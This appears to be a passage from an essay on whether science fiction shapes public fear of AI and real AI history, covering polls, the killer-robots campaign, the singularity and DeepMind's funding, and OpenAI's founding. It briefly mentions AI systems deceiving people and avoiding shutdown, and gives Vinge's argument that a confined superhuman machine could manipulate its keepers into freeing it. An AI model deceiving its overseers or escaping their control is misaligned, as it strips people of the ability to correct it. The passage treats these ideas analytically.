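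Warnings from people in the industry fit the timing of the polls best. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Politico ran its poll the same month. Quinnipiac introduced its results with a reference to recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own against people's wishes.

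Something similar had happened in Britain in 2023, when the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival jumped by ten points. YouGov (2023) had been tracking these views for six years. That same year, ChatGPT became a household name, and senior figures in the field signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

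In 2023 the warnings arrived together with a chatbot that anyone could try, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which frightened people more. Pollsters also ask about AI more often when it is in the news, so polls are more likely to record concern at its peak than in a quiet month. But American concern fell during 2024 even as AI kept improving, which suggests that attention matters. If AI's abilities alone scared people, concern should have kept rising.

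Company leaders' warnings could frighten people even though 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. People may believe a warning from someone they distrust if it seems to go against that person's interests. In Politico's poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were talking about extinction as a marketing stunt.

People who know more about AI tend to see more danger in it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, scored them on how well they knew what current AI can do. Of those with high scores, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. The top sources of information about AI included social media, traditional news and science communicators.

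This is weaker evidence than it seems that facts rather than films cause the fear. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the questionnaire mentioned critics' warnings of "extreme risks" before asking people for their views. The knowledge test partly measured whether people knew that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. Anyone who knew that had already heard some of the most worrying news about AI, so it is unsurprising that the high scorers were worried.

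### The fear that looks least like a film

A machine uprising is not near the top of people's worries about AI, which suggests that films don't set the level of fear. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 63% of Americans were very concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions and 54% about privacy, but only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. Even after that September's warnings, 52% chose the humans and 33% chose the machines.

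Films probably affect how people picture the danger, and they may make a warning easier to understand. After forty years of Skynet, someone who reads that an AI company has lost control of its system doesn't need much explanation. Brewer's finding about fans who talk about technology fits this idea, since the films may matter most when people are discussing something real. The same familiarity could also make a warning easier to laugh off, and the polls can't show which reaction is more common. They do show that concern fell and then recovered while the famous films stayed the same, so the films are a poor explanation for how much people worried at any given time.

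## The campaign against killer robots

In April 2013 an international coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, the formal name for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. A remote-controlled drone doesn't count, because a person decides when it fires. The campaign took its name from popular culture. Human Rights Watch, one of its founders, had already used the phrase in the title of a 2012 report, *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*.

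Critics said the name exploited fears that films had created. Gregory McNeal, writing in Forbes shortly before the launch, accused Human Rights Watch of using "scare tactics" to simplify a complicated legal and technical question. Other commentators assumed that films had inspired the campaigners themselves. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who had studied the debate since 2007, investigated both ideas.

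### What moved the campaigners

Scholars of international relations had often asserted that popular culture affects global policy, but few had investigated whether it does. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners at length and both observed and took part in key campaign events. She found that fiction had not driven the campaigners in the way commentators assumed.

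Carpenter says in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post from the same research, that journalists and independent bloggers did most of the science-fiction framing. In May 2013 The Economist ran a piece called "Terminator or Robocop?", and a year later a Wall Street Journal blog published "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations".

The campaigners did use films. Carpenter says they told her they had chosen the campaign's name mainly to interest the media, and in February 2014 Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, published an article on its website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". But Carpenter's finding concerns where the campaigners' worry came from, which is a separate question from whether they used films to explain it.

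Carpenter also noticed that people who disagreed sharply about the weapons often knew the same films and made the same jokes. The silliness softened their arguments and gave them a sense of belonging to one nerdy group. Even when nobody changes their mind, the films make it easier for opponents to keep talking, which may matter in a negotiation that lasts for years.

These campaigners had a reason to play films down, though, since critics were using films to discredit them. It helped that Carpenter attended the events, because she could hear what people talked about when nobody had asked them about science fiction. She is a science fiction fan, which probably made her quicker to notice the jokes and perhaps more inclined to think they mattered. Her evidence is fairly good against the idea that campaigners were acting out a film plot, but it can't rule out the influence of a film that someone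 saw as a child and never mentions.

Carpenter (2013) suspects that unease about killer robots may have drawn people to films about robot uprisings, rather than the films causing the unease. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, she points out that Hollywood has made many kinds of armed robot, and that the stories don't all end in an uprising. She asks why the uprising became the popular image, and suggests that people were already uneasy about machines that decide to kill.

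### Does the name frighten people?

The effect of the name on the public is easier to test. Carpenter surveyed 1,000 American adults through YouGov from 10 to 12 May 2013, about a month after the campaign's launch. She asked how they felt about letting machines make lethal targeting decisions, then whether they supported a campaign for a ban. Half read dry language about autonomous or robotic weapons, while the other half read about "lethal robots" in the first question and "killer robots" in the second.

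Overall, 55% opposed the weapons, including 39% who were strongly opposed, according to the university's *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013). The wording barely affected opposition to the weapons or support for the ban. Carpenter concluded that people were afraid of taking humans out of the decision, "not simply scared of the label".

The survey could have missed a modest effect. Its margin of error was 3.6 percentage points for the whole sample, or roughly seven points for a comparison between two halves of it. A scarier name could therefore have added three or four points to opposition without Carpenter detecting it, but it couldn't plausibly have produced most of the 55%.

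The test may also have understated the name's effect. Both halves of the sample read that machines would make the decision to kill, which could alarm people even without the word "killer". People skimming headlines see the name without that explanation. The name could also put off diplomats or officers who find it childish, which a survey of the general public would not detect.

People's own explanations support Carpenter's reading. In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, Carpenter (2013) reports that 53% of respondents supported the ban campaign. Only 10% strongly favoured the weapons, while 16% somewhat favoured them and 18% were unsure. When she asked for reasons, opponents mentioned malfunctions, machines' lack of conscience, and the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters. Some feared that dictators would use the weapons. Few people gave science fiction as a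 reason, though one unsure respondent wrote that the idea sounded like "too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life".

Active-duty military personnel were more likely than civilians to oppose the weapons, with 73% against, although supporters' main argument was that the weapons would protect troops. Service members would make up only a small part of a sample of 1,000, so the exact figure is uncertain. The result is still evidence against the idea that opposition came from people who knew war only from films.

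### The dispute with Horowitz

Public opinion had unusual legal importance in this debate because of the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. Under the clause, where no specific rule covers conduct in war, people remain protected by general principles, including the "dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would offend that conscience, and Carpenter's survey seemed to support the argument.

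The political scientist Michael Horowitz then repeated a version of her question with added context. He told some respondents that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they worked better than the alternatives, and told others that they worked no better. Without this context, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context and it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

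Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios gave people reasons to accept the weapons but none to reject them. If he had described robots malfunctioning or killing civilians, she argued, opposition would have risen. She also thought he had failed to measure conscience, which concerns what people think is right, because he had asked them to consider what was useful. In her words, he had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer" his survey questions.

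Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He wanted to know whether people would still oppose autonomous weapons after hearing the arguments that politicians were likely to make. Most people know little about these weapons, so their first answer may not be a settled opinion, and somebody who dislikes all weapons would count as an opponent of autonomous ones. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and Horowitz needed to learn how firmly, so he left out a scenario in which the weapons performed worse.

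Horowitz and Carpenter disagreed less about the results than about what they imply. Horowitz showed that a government with a military argument could persuade some people to accept the weapons, which is important for predicting what the public would tolerate in a war. But people often accept things in an emergency that they still think are wrong, so his results are little help in judging whether the weapons offend the public conscience. Carpenter's plain question comes closer to measuring that, though only for Americans and only for their first reaction.

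Across the two surveys, changing the weapons' name had no measurable effect on opinion, but changing what people believed the weapons would do had a clear one. The comparison is rough because the samples were different and Horowitz's was not nationally representative. Still, it suggests that critics of the campaign would gain more by arguing that the weapons save lives than by complaining about the word "killer".

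### An effect on fans only

Kevin Young and Carpenter later tested the effects of the films as well as the name, in an experiment they describe on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and television franchises they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half the sample saw the list before answering questions about autonomous weapons, so they had just been reminded of the films when they gave their views. The other half saw it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also compared people who read the phrase "killer robots" with people who read a neutral term.

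Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. The result for the name probably does not independently confirm Carpenter's earlier one, because the two researchers describe it as the finding of an "earlier exploratory analysis" and seem to have reanalyzed the same survey with better statistics.

People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and more likely still if they had seen the list of films first. Young and Carpenter call the effect strong, but it appeared only among the most devoted fans.

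The fans' greater opposition may again be due to self-selection, but respondents were randomly assigned to see the list of films first or last. If fans who saw it first were more opposed than fans who saw it last, being reminded of the films is the most likely cause. The experiment is therefore better evidence that thinking about films can sway a fan's answer than that watching the films made fans oppose the weapons.

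Even the effect of the reminder could be a fluke, since comparing several groups within a sample makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. Devoted fans were a small part of the sample, and only about half of them got the reminder. Brewer and colleagues used a larger sample and found no overall link between watching science fiction and opposing AI in general. Both findings could be right, because an armed robot is much closer to the plot of *The Terminator* than a chatbot is.

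If the effect is real, it would barely change national opinion. If one person in ten is a devoted fan and a reminder raises opposition among fans by twenty points, opposition in the whole country would rise by two points, too few for a survey of this size to detect. Fans could have disproportionate influence if many of them write about technology or build it, though Carpenter's interviews give little sign that films drove the campaigners.

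The finding of no effect on everyone else is also narrow, because a list of titles only reminds people of films they already know.

### Thirteen years on

In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The treaty already has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots hoped for another. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives its count of supporters halfway through the conference. But members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

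Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still had delegates negotiating an "instrument" that included prohibitions and restrictions, but it left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases had been removed by half past three. The final text commits governments to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

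Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the final block to Russia and reports that the convention's 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Løvold, who plainly wants a treaty, says the United States had helped to weaken the text. Jurist, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), blames both countries.

The campaign has been much more successful at getting attention than at getting a treaty. The headline of an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), still used the campaign's phrase. The name probably helped keep the subject in the news, although nobody knows how much coverage a Campaign to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons would have had.

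Carpenter found most of the public's opposition already in place when the campaign was a month old, so attention didn't create it. The coalition also needed more than a memorable name, because its members talk to different audiences. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, made its appeal during the conference in terms of those laws. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) calls on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The Future of Life Institute calls the weapons "Slaughterbots", after a short film it released in 2017 about swarms of tiny drones that hunt people down. Governments can respond to either appeal, and 98 of them wanted binding rules. Løvold heard that the head of Russia's delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, and favourable polls in America or a better film would not have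 changed that.

Supporters of a ban now want to go around the veto. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) says they must take the issue elsewhere, which would let willing governments write a treaty without the others. Campaigners against anti-personnel landmines won a treaty this way in 1997, after talks under the same convention had failed to produce a ban. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined that treaty.

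## The singularity, from novels to the first money for DeepMind

The singularity is the supposed point after which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. A science-fiction writer made the idea famous, and in 2010 it helped the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google later bought, reach their first big investor. The link from fiction to real AI is less clear than it looks, because the idea owes as much to a statistician and one of DeepMind's founders got it from a book of forecasts.

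### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War and helped design one of the earliest electronic computers. In the late 1950s he spent a few weeks at IBM, where he assessed the Perceptron, a machine that learned simple patterns with a network of artificial neurons. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat traces Good's argument partly to this work, which persuaded Good that such networks were as likely as programming to produce an intelligent machine.

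In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a human baby's for many times the price, and "the baby Newton" for only slightly more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow.

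I. J. Good tightened the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

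The argument depends on how much better each machine is than the last. If each one designs a successor that is 10% more capable, then after fifty generations the newest machine is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. But if each improvement is only half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), no machine is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. Good's definition is consistent with either outcome. In 1962 he had considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that it did not. He also guessed that the explosion would come in 1978.

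Good began the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which Barrat got from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

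In a passage of the 1965 paper that Barrat quotes, Good conceded that his remarks might seem fanciful, but thought them "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) records that he went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, Good and Marvin Minsky discover in the 1980s how to generate neural networks automatically, which allows engineers to grow a brain like HAL's. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes that Good later wished Clarke had said the 1990s.

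### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who have skipped far into the future find that the rest of humanity disappeared while they were away. They argue about whether it died out or became something they can't understand.

Vinge had already described the idea outside fiction. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of articles, calls an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". But writing fiction probably helped him to see the problem. Vinge later recalled that writers who tried to extrapolate technology had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations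 led to something unknowable in the near future. When a writer like that can't come up with a believable plot, the failure is also evidence about the assumptions behind the plot.

Vinge (1993) made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He borrowed the word "singularity" from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had used it to describe accelerating progress in general, but Vinge considered the arrival of minds greater than ours the essential part.

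Vinge described four ways this could happen. Engineers might build an intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought that improving people with computers would very likely be easier than building AI from nothing.

He didn't think governments could prevent the singularity, even if they were terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set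 them free. Building in rules like Asimov's laws would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

Vinge also described how he could be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because people wouldn't be able to automate the increasingly complex design work. Parts of the paper read like a story, and Vinge cited a Greg Bear novel that depicts the change taking only hours. But his argument rests on competition and trends in computing, so a reader can dispute it without having read any of Vinge's novels.

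### Kurzweil's curves and Legg's career

The inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the idea with charts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he plotted how much computing power a thousand dollars had bought over the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to microchips. He extended the curve and predicted human-level machines by about 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the singularity would come in 2045.

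One of Kurzweil's readers was Shane Legg, a software engineer from New Zealand who later co-founded DeepMind. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, Legg read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2001 and came to believe its claims that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Legg told TIME that he estimated at the time a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took this seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he started a PhD in Switzerland, with a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence".

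This is better evidence of a book's influence than most testimony. Legg names the book and the two claims that convinced him, and he changed career within about two years. The first published record of the forecast that TIME mentions is a 2011 interview, so readers have to trust his memory for the original date. But he has kept to the forecast since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives the same odds for a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do.

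Kurzweil's book was non-fiction, though, and Legg says its growth curves convinced him. His next work also drew on mathematical theory that neither Kurzweil nor Vinge could have supplied. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg discusses the theory behind his thesis, including an idealised agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter.

Fiction played a clearer part in the career of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has said that he found the singularity as a teenager in a collection of Vinge's stories. But Vinge also explained the idea outright in his notes on the stories, so it's hard to say whether the plots or the notes influenced Yudkowsky more. Yudkowsky later co-founded the Singularity Institute. By 2010, he, Shulman and colleagues were describing its aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence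 explosion. The institute also ran conferences, one of which proved very useful to DeepMind.

### A year's preparation for one minute with Thiel

The Singularity Summits began in 2006 and brought together researchers, futurists and investors. Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire, funded them. At the 2009 Summit, he said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

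Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, spoke at the next Singularity Summit, in August 2010. He had met Shane Legg at University College London the year before. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture was an "alibi" for getting a minute with Peter Thiel. His talk was called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", and the name DeepMind appeared in the corner of his first slide, the company's first mention in public.

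*Book Review*, an essay on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, adds that Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Yudkowsky worried that AI might be catastrophic, but he helped two people who wanted to build it find their first major backer.

Hassabis used chess to get Thiel's attention at a party at the investor's home, according to Business Insider's summary of a New York Times article. He said that the best players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. Hassabis recalled that he knew Thiel loved chess and expected the subject to be his "unique hook in". Thiel agreed to meet him, Legg and their third co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, the following day.

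Thiel invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider. Hodson puts his investment at £1.4 million of a £2 million total, which is roughly the same sum at 2010 exchange rates. Hassabis officially founded the company that November. When Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014, early investors made a 5,000% return, which would have turned £1.4 million into about £70 million.

These accounts are consistent but not fully independent. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* reports, and the chess story is also his. Hodson interviewed 25 other people, most of them anonymously, because Hassabis refused to talk to him.

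### Hassabis and the Culture

Hassabis is also one of the best-known admirers of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which feature benevolent AIs called Minds. Boucher and McAvan (2026) collect his statements about the series in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. He called it "brilliant" on Twitter in April 2018, and said in a 2020 podcast that it showed how the universe would look after humanity had built AI and lived alongside it. Boucher and McAvan also quote him calling the books "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future".

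Hassabis's statements with known dates come from more than seven years after he founded DeepMind. By then he was explaining AGI to the public, and a popular utopia is a convenient way to do that. The novels may still have influenced him when he was young, as "formative" suggests, but the other influences on him show up earlier in what he did. He was playing chess at four and teaching himself to program at eight. As a teenager he helped to make *Theme Park*, a game whose AI reacted to how each person played. According to UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, he was at Cambridge in 1994 when he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a non-fiction book about minds and formal systems, and concluded that logic alone couldn't produce intelligence. In 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human player of Go, which DeepMind did in 2016.

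He then did a PhD in neuroscience because he thought he needed to understand the brain before he could build AGI. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, when asked for the best outcome, he talked about curing diseases and finding new sources of energy.

A different novel, Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game*, may have shaped how Hassabis thought such work should be organised. *Book review*, a second essay on Mallaby's biography, says that he identifies strongly with its hero, Ender Wiggin, a boy who trains on a space station for a war against aliens. Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to create safe superintelligence, and calls this a mash-up of Ender's station and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. But the Manhattan Project was real, and could have suggested the same plan without the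 novel.

Banks's other famous readers did very different things. Elon Musk named his family office Excession, after one of the novels. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite", and Amazon tried to turn the novels into a television series. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Yet when Facebook tried to buy DeepMind a year or two earlier, Hassabis turned down its higher offer because he thought Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Journalists rarely ask which novels were formative for the many thousands of other people who read the same books but didn't found anything.

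Boucher and McAvan, who are very critical of these executives, suggest that technology leaders can use the novels as a ready-made vision to describe and justify their plans. They don't think fiction simply determined what the executives did. Their view fits the dates of Hassabis's statements better than the idea that he founded DeepMind to bring about the Culture.

### Goals, introductions and money

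The idea of the singularity could have helped DeepMind by giving its founders a goal, bringing people together, or persuading someone to fund the company.

There is good evidence that the idea of the singularity shaped Legg's goal of building intelligent machines, which came largely from Kurzweil's forecasts. The evidence for Hassabis is weak. Mallaby writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd", and his interest in intelligent machines seems to have grown out of games.

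The evidence is strongest that the idea of the singularity brought people together. The Summit was a documented event with a date and a programme, and both Hodson and the review of Mallaby's book describe it as the founders' way to Thiel. The idea didn't bring the founders themselves together, since Legg and Hassabis met as researchers and Suleyman was a childhood friend of Hassabis. Few investors in 2010 would have wanted to hear about AGI, when most AI researchers dismissed predictions like Legg's. A conference about the singularity was one of the few places where a founder could discuss AGI on stage and expect to meet a billionaire who wanted it built sooner.

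It is less clear whether the idea also persuaded Thiel to invest. He had said what he wanted a year before he met Hassabis, so nobody had to convince him AGI was worth building. But according to the second review of Mallaby's book, he invested partly because the company was contrarian, and by late 2012 he had stopped because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. AI becoming mainstream should have encouraged someone who cared only about bringing the singularity closer. Thiel's belief probably made him willing to listen to the founders, and ordinary investment reasons then mattered at least as much.

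Without the Summit, Hassabis might have found another investor or reached Thiel some other way, since he was plainly persistent. But he would have lost time, and DeepMind might have been a smaller company when Google took an interest. Fiction contributed indirectly. Vinge's stories helped recruit Yudkowsky, whose institute ran the conferences and who introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

### Rapture and the golem

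Critics have often compared belief in the singularity to a religion. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, sees it as a vision of the end times and repeats the joke that it is "the rapture of the geeks". Hodson found the 2010 Summit's programme rather messianic, with talks on "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". Believers have also used religious language. Good hoped for a "deus ex machina", and Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and said he might wish to become one.

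Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, traces the pattern back to the golem, a clay man whom a rabbi of Prague brings to life in Jewish legend. Minsky and another AI pioneer, Joel Moses, both grew up hearing from their families that they were descended from that rabbi, though they doubted this had influenced them much.

If people believe in the singularity because they long for immortality, their confidence is poor evidence that it will happen, and agreement among many such believers adds little. But the longing doesn't make them wrong. Musa Giuliano also quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who drew a practical warning from old tales about wishes. In these tales, magic grants what people ask for instead of what they meant, and in 1964 Wiener expected learning machines to do the same. Engineers can test that warning on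 a real system.

Good's argument can be judged the same way. It fails if each generation of machines gains much less than the one before, which researchers can measure. Legg's forecast is even easier to check, since 2028 is little more than a year away. Grba objects that nobody has a robust definition of intelligence, and that technology companies are unlikely to share the benefits of the singularity with everyone. Those objections also have to be judged on their merits.

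## Science fiction in the founding and products of OpenAI

Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in December 2015 and left its board in February 2018. He later sued OpenAI along with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had turned a charity he had funded into a business that made them rich. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On his first day of testimony, Musk referred to an insult and two works of science fiction to explain why OpenAI was founded.

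### The Terminator in court

Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's testimony that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia. Musk worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

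Musk then said in his testimony that AI "could kill us all" and that nobody wanted a "Terminator outcome", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026). He hoped for "a Gene Roddenberry outcome, like Star Trek", referring to the show's creator. Two days later, when his own lawyer asked about the worst case, Musk brought up the Terminator again.

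"We're not going to talk about extinction in this case," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said during the OpenAI trial, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*. SFist also quotes her saying of the jurors, "They got it. It's enough." She told the lawyers that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley and an expert witness for Musk, could not discuss extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The jury had to consider what OpenAI's leaders had promised Musk about his donations, which didn't require knowing how dangerous AI is.

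Musk's talk of extinction did have a legal use, though. As TechRadar's *The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation* points out, it supported his claim that the founders intended something more than successful products. OpenAI's turn to profit looks worse the greater the disaster the company was meant to prevent.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as late, the court never decided why he and the others had founded OpenAI, and his explanation is still one party's account, given more than ten years later.

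### What the founders wrote at the time

Better evidence also came out of the lawsuit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' messages from court filings and OpenAI's own posts. In the first, dated 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. A month later he proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all".

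The later messages are mostly about Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that the company's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, and told him that the terms he was demanding would let him become a dictator himself.

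The founders, then, feared a person or company with too much power more than a machine that turns on its makers, but they discussed the second danger too. In January 2016 Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable in a very short time, and in 2018 Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

The founders used gentler language in public. Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the launch statement three days before it came out. In both drafts, they said the goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without having to make money, and they warned against concentrating its power. But Musk also told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent", so the statement reflects both what the founders believed and what they thought researchers wanted to hear.

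None of the legible messages mentions a film. The closest is probably the phrase "one mind to rule the world", which sounds a little like the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, but that is fantasy. The lack of film references is only weak evidence that films had little influence, because the published emails have passages blacked out and busy people settle a lot by telephone. Most of the messages are also about salaries, computers and who would be in charge, and people rarely mention films when discussing such things.

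Musk had already made the comparison before the trial. In June 2014, a year before Altman's first email, he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, and mentioned *The Terminator* when explaining the danger. A film villain also came up at OpenAI's launch, though the journalist Steven Levy seems to have introduced him. Levy asked whether giving AI to everyone would also empower Dr. Evil, the would-be world ruler in the *Austin Powers* comedies. Altman answered that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, as quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

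Altman had played down the science fiction scenario earlier that year in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015). He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence need not be the "inherently evil sci-fi version to kill us all". He thought it more likely that a machine would be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without hating them. He called *Superintelligence*, a book of philosophical argument by Nick Bostrom, the best thing he had seen on the subject. Musk had publicly recommended the same book in August 2014.

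The story about Page is harder to reconcile with the documents. Page's name doesn't appear in the legible emails, although Google's does repeatedly. The New York Times dates the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in July 2015, by which time Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, dates it to a party in 2013. The quarrel could have made Musk receptive to Altman's email if Isaacson is right, but if the Times is right, it can only have strengthened a decision Musk was already making. In either case, Altman made the proposal, and he had his own reasons for it.

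The films were probably a convenient way for Musk to describe a fear that he and Altman could also explain by argument. The films may have made that fear more vivid for him, but nothing he or Altman wrote in 2015 depends on a fictional plot.

### Fear as a reason to build

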